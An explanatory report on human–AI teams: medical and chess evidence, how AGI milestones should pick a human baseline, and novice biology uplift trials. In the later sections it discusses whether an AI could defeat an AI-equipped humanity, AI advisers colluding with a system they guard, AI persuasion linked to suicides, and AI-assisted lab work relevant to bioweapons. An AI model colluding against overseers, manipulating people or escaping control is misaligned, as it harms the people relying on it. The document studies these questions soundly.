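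*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people and a language model did better together than either did alone. Participants chose how much stock to order, starting from the recommendation of a conventional planning algorithm. Those who also saw a language model's proposal scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 for the better of the person and the language model working separately. All three arrangements used the planning algorithm, so even the "human-only" participants had help from software, though not from generative AI.

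### What chess players add to chess engines

Chess players have teamed up with computers for decades, and the value of the human partner seems to have fallen as engines improved. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess shortly before. Kasparov thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match suggests that AI can reduce the difference in performance between two people, but because both players had a program, it could not show whether a player with a program would have beaten a program alone.

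A 2005 freestyle tournament on the website Playchess came closer to testing this. People, computers and any combination of the two could enter, and the field included Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, and grandmasters using computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to examine particular positions in depth, and concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine. At the time, engines still made errors that a careful person could find by comparing programs and giving them more time. But this was a single tournament, and luck can have a large effect on results over a small number of games.

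Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a freestyle tournament today. Every game so far in the current world final has been a draw, which could mean that people no longer add anything, or that they still find better moves but the improvements are too small to turn a draw into a win. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough. Once every player is above that level, all their games are drawn, even if some players are better than others.

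The draws show that whatever people add does not let one engine user beat another. But no engine enters by itself, so the games don't test whether engine users outperform engines alone. If an engine did enter and drew every game, that would show that people add nothing that affects the result of a normal game, though their moves could still be better than the engine's.

A more sensitive test would pit a person with an engine against the same engine alone, with equal computing time. The games could start from lopsided positions in which one side is close to losing, so that small mistakes lose points. Each contestant would play both sides of every position. Organisers of engine tournaments already use unbalanced openings because too many games would otherwise end in draws.

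People can also make an engine's play worse. One of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error that an engine connected directly to the server would not have made. When an engine almost never errs, its human partner has to be nearly perfect for the pair to do as well as the engine alone.

### Doctors with AI and AI without doctors

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because several trials measured doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI on the same cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, using conventional references with or without GPT-4. Graders scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis, without knowing who had written each answer.

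In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) asked 20 doctors to list possible diagnoses for 302 published cases. The doctors first worked unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and medical references or those plus AMIE, a language model that Google had tuned for diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists; 53 of the doctors saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving their own first answer.

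In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the cases and scoring from the trial by Goh and colleagues, but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 they had set up to work with doctors.

| Trial and AI | What the score measures | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quality of reasoning and diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
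| McDuff and colleagues, AMIE | Right diagnosis in a list of up to ten | 33.6% unaided, 44.4% with search | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | Right diagnosis among the top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | Quality of reasoning and diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 87% |

AI alone has the highest score in every row. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a wider review, also concluded that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

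The trials disagree much more about how far AI helps doctors, partly because they used different comparison groups. In the AMIE trial, doctors with the model scored 18 points above unaided doctors but only 7 points above doctors with search. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors without GPT-4 could use search and medical references, which left less room for a gain. That trial's 2-point difference has a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is still possible. AI may also help more with other medical decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

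The kidney trial shows why a separate group without AI is valuable. Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, the doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the doctors who never got any. Perhaps the AI group made less effort because they knew help was coming. After seeing the suggestions, their accuracy was 32 percentage points higher than on their own first answers, but 20 points higher than the other group's.

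People with AI can also do worse than AI alone when they have information the AI lacks. Doctors in the AMIE trial could see the images and tables in each case, while AMIE received only the text, but AMIE alone did better than doctors using it. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were longer, but it scored about the same when McDuff and colleagues cut each list to the length of the doctor's, so length does not explain the difference. After consulting AMIE, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11.

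Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how this kind of failure happens. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. In some cases they also showed the radiologists an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it. So the radiologists had useful information to add, but they failed to combine it with the AI's predictions.

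The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, becoming more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explain these results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

To illustrate the second mistake, suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist sees a shadow that makes the disease three times as likely to be present as absent, and the AI also reports odds of 3 to 1. If these were independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds would be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%. But if both judgments are based on the same shadow, the odds are still 3 to 1, or 75%, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too confident.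 Agarwal and colleagues showed that giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce the benefit of its help, whereas double counting can make the help harmful.

The study used an AI from 2019 and measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. A better AI would strengthen the case for copying its answers, but it would not stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

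### Can training and better interfaces close the gap?

A common reply to these results is that people have not yet learned to use AI well. This could be true of the trial by Goh and colleagues. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The doctors had to write their own prompts, and only three of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had been using the chatbot weekly or more. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations, such as poor prompting or doctors' attachment to their first diagnosis. GPT-4 appeared to help by 5 points among those who used it more than monthly, but the interval, from −7 to 16, is too wide to tell us much about whether practice matters.

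Everett and colleagues tested a better interface, in which doctors pasted in the case and needed no skill in prompting. In one version, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors answered first, and the AI then compared the two opinions, explained where they differed and criticised both. In the original trial, doctors with GPT-4 had trailed the model by 16 points. With the new tool, they trailed by 2 to 5 points, based on the AI's score of 87% in the main results (the abstract gives 90%). The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, too few to conclude that the gap has closed.

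The transcripts suggested that the new interface also led the AI to follow the doctor's ideas, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. This makes its second opinion less useful, because an AI that has seen the doctor's answer is more likely to repeat the doctor's errors.

Poor prompting can't explain the shortfall in the kidney trial, because every doctor in the AI group saw suggestions prepared in advance. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 right first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. The doctors were therefore too reluctant to change their minds, and accepting GPT-5's answers would have improved their scores by about 20 points.

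Training might reduce this reluctance. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% for doctors without the model. That gain is much larger than in the other trials, but it measures the benefit of having AI after training. Measuring the benefit of the training itself would require another group that had the AI without the course. The comparison also doesn't show whether trained doctors can match the AI.

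Doctors become more willing to accept AI's advice as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted almost all of them. These figures measure agreement with the AI, not accuracy. If the AI was usually right, the radiologists were improving, but they would also have rejected fewer clots if they had merely stopped checking.

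An AI can also help people judge when to trust it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People were more likely to beat both their own unaided score and the AI's when its confidence was more informative. More informative confidence directly addresses the second condition for complementarity. Other aids have a mixed record. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to whether teams beat the better of the person and the AI. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though people may simply have accepted more of the AI's answers.

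Closing the gap is also a lower standard than outperforming the AI. Doctors in the kidney trial could have closed it by copying GPT-5, and so could novices in biology, who have also scored lower with AI than AI did alone. To outperform the AI, people have to contribute something it lacks. The radiologists had the clinical history, and in *AppSci-Bench*, people were better at finding out what the customer wanted. Such advantages may not last. Privacy rules and practical difficulties kept the clinical history out of the AI's training data, but an AI could in principle use it.

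When people have something to contribute, asking them to approve or change every AI answer may be a poor way to involve them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. A system that divides cases between doctors and AI could outperform either alone, even if doctors never learn to use the AI's predictions well. However, the AI would have to be confident mainly when it is correct, because its predictions would determine which cases go to a radiologist.

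## Should milestones such as AGI be judged against people who have AI?

For most purposes, milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) should not be judged against people who have AI. A milestone should mark a change in what machines can do, and that change is easiest to see against people whose tools stay the same. Comparing AI with people who have AI is better suited to testing whether AI could outcompete or overpower them. The best-known definitions of AGI mostly don't specify which comparison to use.

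### Which people, and with which tools

Surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" means that the machines must work without people's help, but the definition does not mention the workers' tools. An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same wording, so researchers answering in different years may have pictured workers with quite different software.

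In the October 2023 survey, the combined forecast of 1,714 researchers was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That date could depend heavily on whether they had in mind workers with or without AI. Suppose an AI drafts better contracts than lawyers who work without AI, but lawyers who use it draft better contracts still. The AI then passes the test for this task when compared with unaided lawyers, but not when compared with lawyers who use it.

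If the workers do have the AI, the AI alone nearly always meets the cost condition, because a lawyer who uses the AI usually costs the AI's fee plus a wage. The milestone then depends almost entirely on quality, and machines reach it only when people can no longer improve on the AI's work at any task. This could happen much later than when machines outperform unaided workers.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" describes the machines, and the definition does not specify which tools the people may use.

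Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), ranks systems by how many people they outperform. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". Morris and colleagues call it an open question whether the people being compared may use tools, "including potentially AI-powered tools", and think the answer may depend on the task. A self-driving car, for example, is better compared with a driver who has modern safety aids than with one who doesn't.

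The list of superhuman systems in "Levels of AGI" makes more sense if the baseline is unaided people. It includes the chess engine Stockfish, which outplays every unaided person but probably could not beat a correspondence player who uses an engine.

Percentiles also stop being a useful measure of progress if people can use the AI being tested. Anyone can copy its answers and get the same score. If most people did that, the AI would stay in the middle of the distribution however good it became, and it could never outperform 100% of them. Comparing the AI with people who use it can show whether they improve on its answers, but it is a poor measure of how far the AI has advanced.

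*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, sets a clearer rule by having AI and people work under the same conditions, including "access to external tools". It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares an AI's score on each with the scores of a large sample of people. The sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, so the standard on specialised tasks is lower than in *Levels of AGI*, which counts only people with the relevant skill.

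The same-tools rule works well for a search engine. If an AI can look up historical events, the test no longer measures what it remembers, but the comparison is at least fair if people can search too. The rule is harder to apply when the tool is another AI. Burnell and colleagues note that modern systems may be able to call other AI systems. If a system can hand part of a task to a copy of itself, the rule seems to require giving people that copy too, and the test would then compare the AI with people who use AI. Burnell and colleagues say that questions about tools need to be considered separately for each test.

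*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question "compared to which humans?" but leaves the details out of scope. It uses AGI for a system about as intelligent as the median person, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for one with superhuman abilities at virtually all tasks.

| Milestone | People in the comparison | Their tools |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Not stated |
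| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Not stated |
| Levels of AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | Left open |
| Above the median on all ten faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | The same external tools as the AI |
| AGI in *From AGI to ASI* | The median person | Not stated |

### The case for leaving AI out

The main advantage of an unaided baseline is that a better AI gets a better result, which an assisted baseline does not guarantee. Suppose an AI scores 70 on a test and its successor scores 80, while unaided people score 50 both times. People using the first model score 64, 6 points below the model alone. By the time the second model arrives, people have become skilled at working with AI and score 82 with it, 2 points above the model alone.

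| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over unaided people | 20 | 30 |
| AI's lead over people using it | 6 | −2 |

The first model passed the milestone under the assisted baseline, but the second, better model failed it. A milestone that machines can reach and then lose because people have improved is of little use for tracking machines' progress. A company could also bring its system closer to "AGI" by making it harder to use, because a confusing interface makes people do worse with the AI and so increases the AI's lead over them.

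Forecasts also need a stable comparison. If a researcher predicted in 2016 that machines would outperform workers by a certain year, readers can check the prediction fairly only if they know whether "workers" meant workers in 2016 or in the target year.

Unaided people are not a perfectly stable baseline either, since they may lose skills they no longer practise. *cyborg evals* (2026) compares finding engineers who have never relied on AI to finding steel made before nuclear testing, which some scientific instruments need because later steel is slightly radioactive. Such engineers are becoming scarce and are no longer typical of their profession. A fixed-date baseline avoids much of this problem.

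A date also helps settle which software counts as AI. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al.) classes the grammar checker Grammarly as "expert" narrow AI and voice assistants such as Siri as "competent". Few people in 2021 worked without AI in this broad sense. "People with the tools of 2021" is therefore a clearer standard than "people without AI", if researchers have results from that year or can reproduce its working conditions.

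### The case for comparing AI with an AI-equipped society

Some arguments about AI risk concern whether a powerful AI could defeat humanity. Comparing the AI with unaided people fits this question badly, because people would still be using their own AI. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI would develop mainly as a collection of services, each doing a limited task such as writing or checking software. People could have superhuman services of this kind before anyone built a superintelligent agent with its own long-term goals. The agent would then face a world that already had comparable abilities, including for defence.

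Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, make a similar argument by distinguishing two kinds of AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI devises strategies whose value becomes clear only over years. They argue that the relevant competition is between people who have short-term AI and a long-term AI that may have short-term AI of its own.

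Barak and Edelman compare two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI firm gains an advantage only if AI is better than the human at setting strategy. They expect this advantage to be small because the distant future is too chaotic for even a very capable planner to predict.

As evidence, they cite Swedish army tests in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on cognitive ability. But this is weak evidence about advanced AI, because small differences between people do not show what a much larger difference would do, and companies may not choose the people who would be best at the job.

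In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". In their view, AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and people have always gained power by using better tools. They consider modern people already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, although human biology has changed little. If AI will not be much more capable than people who use it, keeping control of it becomes much more manageable.

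This argument is a good reason not to infer a loss of human control from an AI's lead over unaided people. An AI could be better than any unaided expert at finding security flaws and still find few to exploit, if defenders had already used similar AI to fix them. But the argument concerns how competition between people and machines would turn out, so it does not require AGI itself to be judged against people who use AI. A system could meet any of the definitions of AGI above in a society well able to control it.

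### What if the help is slow, weak or unreliable?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that their claim is true almost by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves "people with AI", so AI can never outperform them. The objection is right about ideal users, who could always match the AI by copying it, though people who match it only by copying no longer contribute anything. Real people often do worse with an AI than it does alone, so experiments are still needed to find out whether AI outperforms the people using it.

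Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person paired with a chess engine can now hardly do better than defer to it, which they attribute to the limited speed of human thought. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that speed does not explain AI's lead in other fields, such as predicting protein shapes. Accuracy in that field had plateaued at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%.

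*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that people stopped improving on chess engines' play around 2013, while *cyborg evals* says that their contribution was disputed from 2010 to 2017 and gone after that. Neither date comes from a controlled test of players with engines against engines alone. Even if the later date is right, teams of people and engines stayed ahead of engines alone for only about 12 years after AI overtook the best unaided players, which *cyborg evals* dates to 2005. A society that relied on people to improve AI's decisions would therefore need to know how long they could keep doing so.

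People with AI may also be too slow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that if a person must approve every AI decision, either the person ends up approving decisions without properly checking them or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They favour other controls, such as audits, automatic shutdowns and limits on what a system can access. These could save a lot of time, but some decisions would still have to wait for people. In Barak and Edelman's example, the firm with a human chief executive might plan equally well and still lose to a firm that can change its plans every hour.

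People might also be using a weaker AI. In the invented example from the first section, they scored 9 points lower with a 2023 model than with the newest one. The argument for comparing AI with an AI-equipped society is most convincing when both sides have similar systems, and less so if a developer's internal model is well ahead of any the public can use, or if only some institutions can afford the best one. "People with AI" could mean any of these groups, so anyone making a claim about them has to specify the model.

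Finally, the assistants might be untrustworthy. If a company's AI advisers have the same training as the system they are supposed to guard against, they could share its errors or even cooperate with it. Drexler proposed using systems with different designs and limited tasks, which would make cooperation between them harder. That is sensible, but it means we can learn little from the number of AI systems on people's side unless we know how independent those systems are.

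### Two predictions about the limits of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that can test their view. They expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that people already perform close to the best possible level, because the remaining error comes from chance.

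A common measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score, shows what this would mean. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is q and someone forecasts p, the expected score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error. For an event with a 70% probability, the first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who forecasts 65% adds only 0.0025 to this, so even a perfect AI could barely improve on their score.

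But the 70% may reflect only what the person knows. Suppose half of these events really have a 90% probability and half have 50%, and an AI can tell which is which. Its expected score is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the same point, that people can't tell how much of their error is due to chance and how much to their own limited understanding.

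The essay claims that both predictions are "already being falsified", but its evidence does not yet show this. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, by about 20%. The trend is against the prediction, since the institute's trend line shows AI matching superforecasters in mid-2027. But matching them would still not be a meaningful lead over trained people working in teams, which is what the prediction rules out. A clear lead would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, while AI levelling off near the superforecasters' score would support them.

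On persuasion, the essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But the prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people give up little by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test for a similar reason, because the most that participants were asked to give up was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

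The essay also mentions suicides linked to conversations with AI. These grave harms suggest that AI can influence dangerous behaviour, but they don't show whether a trained person would have been less persuasive. The second prediction remains largely untested, and researchers can't ethically test its most serious version by trying to make people harm themselves.

### Should the team get the score?

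A third view is that researchers rely too much on testing AI by itself. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Kulveit and colleagues also want more tests of human–AI teams. Their main concern is that developers try to raise the scores the field pays attention to, and will build systems to replace people if those scores come from AI working alone.

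On the economic side, *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that AI complements people's work when it helps them do new things, but makes them easier to replace and weakens their bargaining power when it copies what they already do.

Kulveit and colleagues cite some evidence that a better AI is not always a better partner. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could make a team of people and AI less effective, because people found a complex model harder to predict. It is less clear that new tests would change what companies build, because employers can save money by automating work whatever the benchmarks measure. Kulveit and colleagues also report that Anthropic's Economic Index classed 52% of tasks as augmenting people's work, up from 47% in 2025. That share rose even though most benchmarks tested AI alone.

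The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on centaur evaluations describes the team's performance, Y, with a production function:

Y = f(K, L)

Here K is the AI's computing budget and L is the number of minutes a person spends on the task. An unaided person scores f(0, L), and the AI alone scores f(K, 0). The formula also gives the value of each extra minute of human time. Suppose the AI scores 70 alone, 76 with ten minutes of human help and 78 with thirty. The first ten minutes add 0.6 points each, and the next twenty add 0.1 each. If a minute of human time costs $1, and another $1 of computing would add 0.3 points, it is worth paying for the first ten minutes but not the next twenty.

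The formula gives an exact meaning to the stricter reading of high-level machine intelligence, in which the workers have AI. Machines reach it when adding human time does not raise the score on any task, meaning f(K, L) is never greater than f(K, 0). A weaker, economic version would require only that extra computing is always a better use of money than extra human time. Haupt and Brynjolfsson did not propose the formula as a definition of AGI, but it would be clearer than "outperforms humans".

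Researchers can score a new model overnight on a benchmark with an answer key, but testing people and AI as a team requires recruitment, ethical approval and many hours of participants' time. To limit the time and effort, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing: AI alone for basic screening, simulated users for quick experiments on collaboration, and real people for systems close to release.

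*CentaurBench* is an example of the second tier. On seven work tasks, the model under test writes advice for a weaker model, which then does the work. The test is cheap and easy to repeat, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably do not reproduce people's biases, fatigue and variety. In the kidney trial, doctors often kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing the right one from GPT-5. A test whose simulated user readily takes advice would not reveal that problem and would make the model look more useful than it is.

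Team scores are also harder to reproduce because they depend on the user. The same model could score 78 with practised users and 64 with beginners, and its score could rise next year simply because people had learned to use it. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI a particularly important source of error and want researchers to measure it early. Testing the same people under several conditions, with larger samples and standard instructions, would also help. But these measures can't produce a single score that holds for all users, so a team result should always include a description of the team.

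For a first trial, Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving real software problems to people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI working at different times. They would also test participants without AI before and after the trial to see whether working with AI had improved their skills. This design could measure both uplift and complementarity, but it needs developers willing to work without AI, whom METR had trouble finding.

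*cyborg evals* avoids that difficulty by comparing people who use current models with people who use the next ones. It also suggests tracking how much of the team's work the AI can do alone. When the AI can do all of it, people are no longer needed for that kind of task. Comparing the two groups is a practical way to measure the change between models, but without an unaided group it does not show how much AI has progressed overall.

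*we need to get serious about uplift studies* says that good data on human–AI teams is lacking, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says its own evaluations are still in preparation. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of AI alone, which they say answer a different question. A claim that a machine has reached AGI depends on what the machine can do alone, so team scores would usefully supplement a milestone but could not replace it.

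### Go, freelance work and open mathematics problems

Three examples show how much the choice of baseline can matter. The first comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go engine much stronger than any unaided player. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was not good at ordinary Go. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save them. One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

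Whether KataGo was superhuman depends on whether AI help before the games counts. Pelrine used no AI during the games, but he exploited a weakness that another AI had found. A rule that bans AI only during a test would therefore count him as unaided. A fixed-date baseline would separate him from players who had never seen the method.

The case also supports Barak and Edelman's argument, because a person helped by a weaker program beat a much stronger one. But the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and KataGo did not learn from its losses during the attack. People facing a dangerous AI might not have these advantages. The case shows that an AI that is superhuman on average can still have serious weaknesses, but not that people with AI will usually find them in time.

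The second case is paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

The professionals had finished the work by October 2025, so none of them could have used a later model. The index therefore has a fixed-date baseline, whether or not some of them used the AI of the time. Because the human work stays the same, a rise from 2.5% to, say, 40% would reflect progress in AI. If the researchers replaced the human work each year with the best that freelancers could do using the newest models, the score might rise much less, and readers could miss most of that progress.

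A client could not choose whom to hire based only on a score of 40%, though. A freelancer could use the new agent too, and might improve on its work in many of the projects where it already matched the original professional. The client would need to compare the results and cost of using the agent alone with those of hiring a freelancer who uses it.

The third example is open mathematics problems, which AI has begun to solve. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Suppose a developer gives a model 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt, and it solves or advances 360 of them (9%) with very little human help.

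These problems are open, so when the model solves one, it does something nobody is known to have done. For some problems, that is a much higher standard than beating one person in a timed test, because many mathematicians may have tried for years. Other problems may have received little attention. The choice of problems also favours the AI, since people's score on open problems is zero by definition. The 9% therefore can't show how the model compares with mathematicians on problems selected in some other way. The baseline isn't strictly unaided either, because anyone working on the problems in recent years could have used earlier AI models.

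If a model could solve open mathematical problems after a single request, any mathematician with access to it could get similar answers with the same prompts. The model would then have no lead over people who use it. But solving the problems this way would still be a large advance over helping mathematicians with their research, and a milestone should record it.

Comparing the model with people who use it would still be useful for the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress. Mathematicians could work on a random sample of these problems with the model, while the model kept working on the same sample alone with an equal computing budget. If the mathematicians solved more, people would still be improving on what the model can do alone, and the model would fall short of the stricter form of high-level machine intelligence, even though it had solved problems that no one else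 had.

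## How much does AI add to what novices can do in dangerous biology?

AI models from mid-2025 helped novices answer hard biology questions on a computer, but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. The evidence comes mainly from two studies published in February 2026. Both tested skills that could also help someone make a biological weapon, and compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet.

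### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to a control group, which can use the internet but not AI, or a treatment group, which can use both. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able and motivated, so a difference in results too large to be luck probably comes from AI. The treatment group keeps the internet because a person planning an attack would have it too, so the trial measures what AI adds to search engines, textbooks and videos.

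The earliest trials in biology were small and involved no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that they mostly tested written planning and finding information. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND both ran trials in 2024. RAND compared teams that had a language model and the web with teams that had only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that RAND's trial had 15 teams and found no significant uplift (P = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time.

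Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a 2024 trial with 30 experts. A year later, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute checked seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

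Researchers also ran two laboratory pilots in 2025, one with eight people and one with ten. The first found no evidence of uplift, and the second found a trend in favour of AI. Both were too small to be conclusive. Even if four of five people succeeded with AI and two of five without it, luck could easily explain the difference.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger laboratory trial between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work involved no dangerous virus.

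All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

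The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant (P = 0.759). Both rates were far below what anyone had expected.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
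| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, though it makes a very large one unlikely. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

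Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI reduces the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

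The participants' progress through the tasks also suggests that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at every later step. In a model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

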